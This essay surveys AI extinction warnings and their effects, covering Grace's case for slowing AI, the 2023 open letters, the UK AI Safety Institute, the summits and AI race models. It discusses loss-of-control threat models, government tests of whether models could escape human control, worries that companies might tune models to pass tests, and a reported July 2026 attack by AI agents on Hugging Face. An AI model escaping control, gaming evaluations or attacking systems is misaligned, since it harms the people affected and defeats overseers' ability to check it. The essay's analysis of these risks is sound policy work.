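In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic and had an obvious interest in presenting him as an accomplice, but he was in a position to know how OpenAI started.

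The founders seem to have believed the warning and concluded that the technology would be safer in their hands than in somebody else's. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful company, which could then take its time. He could not explain OpenAI the same way, because its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and added a third company to the race.

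Some people inside the movement have judged it harshly. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race". The commenter pointed out that the leading companies had all come out of AI safety, that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field, and that a Peking University professor had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States.

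Even without the warnings, somebody would have tried to scale up neural networks once they began to work well. Google and Facebook were both hiring heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. The warnings probably affected who led the field, and they may have brought powerful AI forward by some years, though nobody knows how many. They also led to safety teams that a company without founders worried about the risk might never have set up, so even if powerful AI came earlier, the effect was not entirely bad.

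The people who responded to the warning by building AI were technologists and investors, the audience that the quiet approach had chosen because it seemed more trustworthy than the public. Opponents of open engagement often use this history to argue for silence, but a voter who believes that AI could kill everyone cannot start a laboratory. If this history is a reason not to warn people, it applies at least as much to technologists as to voters. *Superintelligence* complicates this a little, since anyone could buy the book, but its best-documented effect on AI development came through a handful of readers who could afford to hire researchers. Officials are a harder case because they, like technologists, can build what someone warns them about, as Britain and the United States did after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

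### Grace's case for slowing down

In December 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) replied at length to others in the same community who argued against trying to slow AI. Grace went through the reasons her friends and colleagues had given her and was struck by how unevenly they judged difficulty. They would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to ask many people to hold off building a dangerous one.

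Her longest reply is about arms races. In an ordinary arms race, a side uses up 1 unit to build weapons, and whoever has more weapons takes the other's 10 units, so each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. But if everyone loses everything when anyone builds, nobody has a reason to build, because "the prize is mutual death". Most people's beliefs lie between these extremes, so she also considered a game in which building carries a 50% chance of destroying everyone and otherwise works like the ordinary arms race. The average results are as follows.

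| | They build | They hold back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 for each side | −1 for you, −10 for them |
| You hold back | −10 for you, −1 for them | 0 for each side |

Your best choice here is to do what the other side does. If they build, you lose 6 by building and 10 by holding back. If they hold back, you lose 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Two sides that trust each other can therefore both hold back, and neither gains by breaking the arrangement.

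Whether a side should build depends on *p*, the chance that building destroys everyone. On Grace's numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats mutual restraint when *p* is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each side should copy the other, and above 90% neither should build, whatever the other does. Doubling the prize for winning raises the 45% threshold to about 63%. Making extinction ten times as bad, at 100 units, lowers it to about 8%.

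Grace stresses that she invented the numbers, so the thresholds are not estimates. They still show why a warning that conveys only the power of AI encourages racing: it makes the prize look bigger without raising *p*. In the middle range, fear alone isn't enough to prevent a race, because each government must also expect the other to hold back.

A survey Grace cites also weakens her essay's argument. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. In her own example, people with that estimate would still race unless they thought extinction was enormously worse than losing.

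Grace also built a more detailed model, in which two sides divide their effort between safety and speed, and she doubted that its results would match people's intuitions. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, your rival puts everything into speed, and the rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Your best strategy in the model is to put everything into safety, though many people would say you should race. This is because half of your safety work also helps the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for you. The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals will use each other's safety research. Grace concluded only that nobody should assume racing is right without checking.

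### Coordination, China and ignorant regulators

Grace argued that people coordinate all the time without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because nobody gains by it, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress, because other people would stare. People who think coordination is hopeless usually imagine a treaty that every country must sign and every country wants to break. But if superintelligence would kill its builders, spreading accurate information could achieve much of what a treaty would.

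She also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

These examples are evidence against the claim that technology is unstoppable, but they vary a great deal. Countries could reject genetically modified crops because they had other food. Her list also includes nuclear weapons, though the superpowers built tens of thousands of them. Some readers also objected to the comparison with sand. They said a company decides only whether to build a system slightly better than its last one, which usually brings in money and harms nobody. If one of these steps is fatal, nobody knows which, and the least worried company can keep going after the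 others have stopped. Better information helps with this only if it tells people roughly when to be afraid.

Grace made a point about China that Alexander had overlooked. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and someone could tell the Chinese so. She was irritated that people asked what "we" should do, as though only Americans or members of the AI safety community could act. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would, though academics do not set Chinese government policy. Alexander had told policy specialists that a deal with China sounded very hard, but he conceded the point when they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe.

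Grace was less worried than most about ignorant regulators. She argued that badly informed rules routinely slow industries down, usually by accident, and that stopping a technology takes much less understanding than building it. She expected uninformed public hostility to have the same effect, as it had on genetic engineering.

This is a good reply if the only complaint about governments is incompetence and the only goal is delay. It does not address the fear that a government will want superintelligence for itself, since a ministry can burden hospitals and small firms with paperwork while its own laboratory speeds up. Poor rules can also push research in a worse direction. For instance, a limit on spending per training run might lead researchers to look for cheaper methods that are harder to police.

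She had less sympathy for the complaint that slowing AI would betray friends at the companies. She wrote that if companies would punish safety advocates for asking for caution, people should call that a threat. She argued that calling the advocates traitors gets the morality backwards, because nobody has a right to endanger the world.

Another objection is that delay achieves nothing. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says that advocates of slowing down "cannot articulate any mechanism or reason" why a slower pace would lead to more care, apart from Yudkowsky's hope of waiting for more intelligent humans. Grace had suggested several. Safety research continues during a delay, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift very fast, as it did when Covid arrived in February 2020. None of these guarantees that people will use the time well, but someone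 who thinks the present trajectory will probably be fatal could favor delay even if they helped only a little.

### Whom she thought she had to convince

Grace doubted that ordinary people would be hard to persuade. She described talking about AI with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist who ranted at length about the dangers. She suspected that the stubborn sceptics were mostly intellectuals who spent too much time arguing with AI safety people on Twitter. These conversations are anecdotes, and strangers tend to be agreeable, but they are some evidence that people outside an intellectual elite can follow the argument.

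She also guessed that a decent slowdown might need only about ten people, the most important leaders of AI companies, though she said she had little evidence for this. By 2026 there was some evidence. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, pointed out in April that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all called AI a huge and imminent risk to humanity while continuing to build it. She asked what was stopping them from agreeing to pause together. She admitted that they would also need China's leader, but said they were rich, well connected and clever, and she didn't think they were "bringing their A game."

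Getting several of the ten to voice the fear had not produced the pause that Grace hoped for in 2022. This is partly because a company can agree with the warning and still expect rivals outside the group to carry on, while its investors and staff expect it to grow. The lack of a pause weakens the case for the quiet approach, which depends heavily on such people acting on what they believe.

The 2022 essay seems to have changed minds. One reviewer who had hesitated over a draft later judged that it had probably been very influential, and that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it came out. The reviewer thought most of its arguments were good, but disliked how some people had gone on to pursue the goal. Campaigners were winning support with complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would count against many useful technologies. The reviewer thought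 that allying with these people might be wise, but that it is hard to stay in an alliance without your own beliefs starting to blend with your allies'. Soares has a similar objection to replacing the warning about extinction with other complaints, though he wants that warning to be louder.

### Consent

While Yudkowsky, Alexander and Grace argued mainly about what would work, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, asked who was entitled to decide. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the most influential way of studying extinction, which they called the techno-utopian approach. They argued that it mixes the question of how humanity might die out with a vision of a magnificent technological future that most people have never endorsed. As a result, they said, a small, unrepresentative group was choosing for everyone which dangers matter and which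 remedies are acceptable. They wanted to separate the study of extinction from anyone's ideal future, bring a wider range of people into the field and make its policy advice more democratic.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, says that safety and capabilities researchers get along because they both believe humanity should aim for a technological utopia, with AI as the most useful tool for building it. If so, neither side of their friendly argument over how fast to go represented people who don't want that utopia. Transformer describes the early field's attitude as saving the world with "no help, input, or permission required."

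Cremer and Kemp worried that fear of extinction would lend itself to drastic measures, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a way to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology. In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Kemp wrote about a "stomp reflex", the tendency of governments in a crisis to seize emergency powers and abuse them. He and Cremer distrusted both small circles of experts and states that believe they face an emergency, and wartime control of atomic research gave them good reason to distrust both.

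Cremer wrote afterwards that some colleagues had urged the two of them not to publish the paper, partly for fear that donors would stop funding them or their institutions. That would have been a poor reason to suppress an argument, and it illustrated their complaint that the field depended on a few rich donors.

There are better replies to Cremer and Kemp. People can object to being killed without wanting a technological utopia, so the warning about extinction doesn't depend on the philosophy that Cremer and Kemp dislike. Democratic deliberation is also slow, and voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of people in another. But agreeing that extinction would be terrible does not settle how large a chance of it is worth taking for cheaper medicine or national power, or how much surveillance people should accept to avoid it. Experts can estimate some of the odds, but they have no special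 authority to decide these tradeoffs.

This argument favours warning the public over privately briefing security officials, who can act in secret and have the most to gain from exceptional powers. A public warning can still do harm, because frightened voters may be what a government needs to claim those powers. Someone who shares both of Kemp's worries would want the warning to come with demands that any powers the government takes have time limits and outside oversight.

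## The 2023 open letters and the safety summits

In the spring of 2023, the warning about extinction reached newspapers and heads of government. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, so ordinary people could try the technology. Two open letters and a magazine article appeared between March and May. By November, 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed a summit declaration on the risks of AI, and Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test it. Fifteen months later, both governments declined to sign the statement from another summit in the series.

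### Three public warnings

The first open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, with governments stepping in if necessary. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It mentioned propaganda and job losses before "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and it did not use the word "extinction".

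Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 31,000. The launch was messy because somebody shared the letter early and pranksters added false names.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. They admitted that six months was also too short to set up the rules they wanted, but they hoped the pause would create the political will to finish setting them up.

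In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a gradually falling limit on computing power. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

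Some people who shared his fear thought the article would alienate everyone else. In an online discussion, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, defenders replied that any serious arms-control treaty is ultimately backed by force, and that he was only being frank. One commenter showed the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but still favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the article overwrought but wanted safeguards.

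The third warning was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives had agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Several professors at Chinese universities signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

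The statement discussed extinction more plainly than the pause letter did, but it proposed no policy. The heads of three competing companies could therefore sign it without promising to change anything, and their signatures mattered more to one prime minister than any of the proposals did.

### The first official reactions

On 30 March a reporter asked the White House whether it would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to the previous October's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the transcript records laughter (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). The reporter said the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre mentioned the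 process again, thanked him for the drama and moved on.

The exchange shows how far extinction risk was from mainstream political discussion in Washington that spring. It also suggests that Yudkowsky's bluntness got an argument into the briefing room within a day of publication, though not in a form that an official felt a need to answer.

Britain published its plans for AI on the day the letter came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted the government's promise to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors. Two months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk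 would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them.

### How Britain got a safety institute

Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that the warnings "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. Hayward (2023), in the New Statesman, linked the government's tougher talk to both scientists' apocalyptic warnings and panic about ChatGPT, and asked whether the policy had really changed.

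Britain set up its AI taskforce in April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, so the statement could not have prompted it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies, helped design it on the model of the unit that had obtained Covid vaccines. The taskforce had £100 million and was at first meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair, two months after he wrote in the Financial Times that companies must slow the race to "God-like AI". In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, he called the £100 million the largest investment in AI safety by any state.

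On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting cited in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got them to agree to let British officials test their newest models before release.

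But the Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May. Either the two people mixed up the order of events, or Sunak had heard about the declaration in advance, which is possible because the executives must have signed it before publication. The joint account of the meeting, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), supports the view that extinction was already on the agenda, since the passage copied in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The declaration therefore cannot have started the government's interest, and officials probably got access to the models before the public had read it.

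The best evidence that the statement mattered is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, in which Sunak quoted the statement in full. He said that people need not lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks. He then announced the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body to examine new models, and said the companies should not be "marking their own homework".

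Politicians often give a respectable reason for something they have already decided to do, and Sunak had other reasons too, saying in the same speech that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. But he could have said that without mentioning extinction. His explanation also suggests that the warning worked because it came from people building the technology, who said it might kill everyone. He might well have ignored the same warning from campaigners alone.

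ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into language models that year, its chair said that ChatGPT had brought them into public consciousness. Without it, three chief executives might never have sat in the cabinet room. Yet ChatGPT had been out for four months when ministers published their light-touch plans in March, and those plans included no body to test for loss of control. Probably ChatGPT drew the attention and the warnings influenced how the government responded. But GPT-4 also came out in March, too late to affect much of the drafting, so the warnings may not explain all of the change.

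None of this led to binding rules. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for regulators and an enforced halt, but Sunak provided government researchers instead.

### Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some politicians, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted participants to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

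He got most of the wording he wanted. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control, but it did not mention extinction. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, listed other results, including an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change and an agreement that governments would test models. Bengio was to lead the first report on the science. Companies took part voluntarily, and nobody could punish them for withdrawing.

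Clifford told a House of Commons committee the following week that the summit was most significant for putting AI safety on the international agenda. It succeeded by his own standard. *On the UK Summit* lists a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action as the first of his September objectives. The summit also gave each government some evidence that its rivals had heard the warning, and governments would need such evidence to coordinate. However, a declaration is weak evidence of what governments believe, because signing it required so little of them.

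Others disliked the summit's subject. In *AI Safety Summit*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argued that Britain need not have given its full support to the story of frontier risks, because software was already making harmful decisions about people's welfare payments and credit scores. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* judged the summit a very good idea on the whole, despite Sunak's "silly decision" to interview Musk on stage.

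### Biden's order and the paid fellows

Two days before Bletchley, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful future AI models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of safety tests. Researchers at the University of Cambridge said this was a partial step towards requiring companies to evaluate their models. Of the year's measures in London and Washington, the order came closest to a binding rule on frontier AI, but its reporting threshold was so high that no known model had reached it.

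The order is harder to connect to the open letters than Sunak's institute is. The White House process that Jean-Pierre described had begun before the letters, and much of the order dealt with privacy, civil rights and jobs. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after a Camp David screening of a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The film was one influence among several, but it shows that presidents also come to fear AI for reasons unrelated to campaigning.

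Advisers seem to have had a more direct effect. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a think tank, had helped shape the order's reporting rules and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had earlier funded OpenAI. In October Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruited and trained the specialists.

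Critics said that a billionaire's foundation was steering legislators towards speculative dangers and away from harm AI was already doing. They also suspected regulatory capture, because people in the same network favoured licences for powerful models. Such licences could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, and some of the leading companies had close ties to the funder.

The replies were fairly good. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' policy work. Outside organisations have paid for congressional fellowships for decades, partly because Congress employs few scientists of its own. Politico itself found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so reporters had not uncovered secret payments.

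These replies answer the charge of corruption better than the complaint about candour. If an adviser fears extinction but talks to legislators only about reporting thresholds, opponents who find out can argue about the adviser's motives instead of AI. An adviser who had stated the fear openly would have less to explain. The articles do not show how many fellows hid such a fear, if any did, and nobody has traced a lost vote to the articles. They did give people who already opposed regulation a convenient story about worried billionaires. The insider approach may still have been worthwhile, since an outside adviser who influences an executive order has achieved more than most people who sign letters.

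### The reversal

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his administration set out to win a race for AI. Biden could act quickly because he didn't wait for Congress to pass a law, but this also meant that his successor could undo the order without a vote in Congress.

The next month France hosted the AI Action Summit, which put more emphasis on investment and the public benefits of AI. In Paris, Vance told the delegations that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Britain therefore refused partly because it found the statement too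 weak, and not simply out of contempt for safety.

A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the fourth summit, counting a smaller one in Seoul in 2024, the title no longer included the word "safety". India, which hosted that summit in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit and emphasized economic development and wider access to AI.

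American voters had changed presidents for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the new president opposed much of what the old one had done, so this reversal does not show that warning governments backfired. But it counts against the hope that official acceptance of the danger would be hard to undo. Leaders who had acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm in a joint declaration left office, and their successors felt little obligation to act on it. In Britain, the Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had still not introduced a bill.

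Sunak seemed to lose interest in guardrails. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reported that his view had "softened considerably" and quoted him as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate." He said this was because companies were working well with the security researchers in London who tested their models. His position on regulation had changed less than Olson implies, since he had also declined to rush into it in 2023. The main difference was that he had then given a temporary reason for waiting, and now gave a reason to leave things as they were.

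### The tests that continued

The British institute survived a change of government and a change of name, and in 2026 it was still testing frontier models, the most capable ones that companies build. TIME reported that by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them (Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) before their public launch. Researchers checked whether the models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks or escape human control. The institute had also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart.

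In negotiating the access, officials had learned how little power they had. The companies had promised "early or priority access" without defining it. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which would have let it study the models much more closely. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want the same. Officials dropped the request and later admitted in private that asking for the weights had been a mistake, since they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

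They still worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's work or make individual testers identify themselves. This protects the tests from interference but gives no one the authority to stop a launch. The institute often keeps its results confidential, including whether a company acted on them. Outsiders can therefore see that the warnings and the meetings around them changed what developers do before a release, but not how much safer the released models are as a result.

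David Krueger, a computer scientist who spent six months helping to set up the institute, is much harsher. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he has called many of the methods "silly" and "BS" compared with the size of the problem. He left in early 2024 and now campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI, possibly by ending the production of advanced AI chips. He is right that no test can control a superintelligence. But if a government ever imposes limits, it will need officials who can tell what a model can do, and Britain had hardly any in 2022.

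Others copied the AI Safety Institute, and by late 2024 it belonged to a network of ten such bodies. The expert report that Bengio leads also continued, with a new edition in 2026. These results are modest for a year in which people compared AI to nuclear war, but the quiet approach of the previous fifteen years had produced no government testing programme. Private contacts also mattered, because Britain got its access through talks with executives whom Clifford already knew. The open warning gave Sunak a reason to ask for access, and the insiders knew whom to ask and roughly what the companies would accept.

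### Crying wolf

Even people who welcomed the attention in 2023 worried that it had come too early. If dangerous AI was still twenty or thirty years away, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some familiar harms, such as bias and disinformation, but no catastrophe. People would remember the letters as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that many think predicted a collapse that never came. Politicians who had spoken up would feel foolish, and the warning would have lost its force just as the real danger began. The suggested remedy was to say clearly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with researchers who worked on present harms, since those researchers might soon seem to have been right.

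Others expected visible progress in AI to protect the reputations of people who had spoken out early. The counter-argument was that impressive and useful products would make people relax. If millions of people used an AI every day and it never hurt them, they would find talk of extinction harder to believe.

In June 2023, Clifford said that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, as reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). By June 2025 nothing of the kind had happened, though Clifford, like Coxon, had said only that it could. The open letters have held up better, because the extinction statement gave no date and the signatories of the pause letter did not claim that the next model after GPT-4 would be fatal. Critics can still point out that companies went on to train much stronger models without disaster.

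For a while the worry looked justified. By the Paris summit in 2025, safety was unfashionable, and Amodei later blamed the backlash partly on how people had talked in 2023. Events since then have mostly counted against the worry. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a bolder statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree it can be done safely. It has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Alarm grew after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and people who had warned early mostly gained credibility.

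The crying-wolf objection has therefore failed so far, largely because AI advanced faster than the people who raised it had expected. They might well have been right if progress had been slow. The objection could return if the capabilities of 2026 systems level off, and critics would then have more warnings to quote.

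## The extinction warning in American national-security policy, 2024 to mid-2026

Britain responded to the warnings of 2023 by setting up a research institute. Opponents of open engagement expect a worse response from the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, a powerful rival in China and armed forces that want the technology. They think American officials who hear how powerful AI is will race to own it. This is probably the strongest argument that warnings do harm, and American policy since 2024 is a rough test of it.

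### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI, between zero and a maximum called µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety effort between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety effort is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety effort of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

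Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who builds a safe AI first, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams can also have one of three levels of information about capability: they know no team's capability, not even their own; they know only their own (private information); or they know every team's (public information).

When two teams have enmity 1 and µ is 2, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as half the full range of capability. With no information, both teams take every precaution. If one team cut its safety effort by 0.02, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. But it already had an even chance of winning, and those wins would now carry a 2% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by one percentage point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team benefits from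 cutting and the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety effort of 0.7, the other team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3. That would give the second team almost a 30% chance of success, which it would take because losing is worth nothing to it at enmity 1. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety effort to 0.4. The second team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is about 42%.

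With private information, the average risk is 33%. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster if µ stays at 2 and the enmity or the number of teams changes.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
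| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams learn when cutting corners will help them most. Without it, cutting corners slightly brings only a small average gain. A team that knows its rival is close can gain much more, and its rival has to respond. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but in the two-team example the teams without this knowledge were already careful. The order of the last two columns can change when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, so that public information is safer than private information. Outside the model, secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to make an agreement.

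The dangerous knowledge in the model is about which team is ahead. At all three levels of information, the teams know equally well that a careless winner causes a disaster. The result therefore applies much more to leaked test scores or intelligence about Chinese progress than to a warning that superintelligence could kill whoever builds it, and it is not a reason to keep governments ignorant of extinction risk.

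In the model, a warning would work by changing enmity, which is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against one's own victory. An official who thinks defeat by China is as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1. If the official comes to think that extinction is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, enmity falls to 0.5. If the other side changes its mind in the same way, the risk with public information falls from 42% to 23%. But a briefing that only makes victory look more valuable raises enmity again. For example, doubling the distance between victory and defeat raises it from 0.5 to about 0.67.

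A warning might also change the number of teams. A government adds a team if it starts its own project, but removes several if it merges its companies into a single project. A "Manhattan Project" for AI could therefore lower the risk by reducing the number of teams, but also raise it because the remaining teams would be states that fear each other.

More recent models let the players stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), progress by any firm adds to a danger that all of them share. When that danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor one another properly, they end up in a war of attrition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. These results favour warnings that persuade all sides, but they assume that the players will fear disaster enough to stop.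 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, argues that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### The half-informed government

Some effective altruists illustrate the fear of a state race with a graph that has a valley in it. The horizontal axis shows how "awake" a government is to advanced AI, and the vertical axis shows how safe the world is. When a government has hardly noticed superintelligence, the world is moderately safe because ordinary politics can still slow the technology. Voters worried about jobs, deepfakes or their children might force restrictions on AI companies.

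A government that understands that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, but thinks the threat is China, treats AI as a matter of national survival, which overrides complaints about jobs or deepfakes. A government that understands that the AI itself is the threat has strong reason to stop the race. Whether to warn a government therefore depends on how likely it is to reach this second understanding rather than stop at the first, and on whether leaving it unaware of superintelligence would have been safe enough.

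The argument explains how an accurate warning could do harm, but it treats several beliefs as a single measure of how awake officials are to AI, as its proponents admit. As in the comparison with 1939, the danger comes from officials who accept that AI will be powerful but not that it might escape control. A speaker who talks about "transformative" AI and Chinese competition but omits extinction to stay credible leads officials directly to that combination of beliefs. The argument is therefore at least as strong against the softened warning as against the plain one.

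This can also happen to people who speak plainly, because listeners choose which parts to believe. One opponent of public warnings gave two reasons to expect trouble, in an exchange with an author who planned a popular book on uncontrollable AI. The first was that misuse is much easier to understand than accidents, so officials will hear that bad people might get a dangerous AI and conclude that good people should build it first. The second was that even officials who believe in accidents may think their own engineers are more careful than the enemy's. Both mistakes are common in other fields, and a clearer briefing might not correct the second.

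What a government does about its companies, its rivals and its own projects is better evidence of where it stands than its speeches are. A government that saw AI as an ordinary industry would argue about subsidies, copyright and exports. One that saw it as a decisive weapon would take control of the leading laboratories or supervise them closely, keep their models secret and deny advanced chips to its rivals. If a government believed superintelligence would kill its builder, it would restrict its own military along with everyone else, pay for ways to check that other countries were complying, and offer those countries a deal.

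### From an essay to the Genesis Mission

*Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the clearest example of an extinction warning turning into a call to race. Until that April he had worked at OpenAI on a team looking for ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, and that such systems would soon produce superintelligence. He expected the American government to respond by starting its own project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" if China reached superintelligence first.

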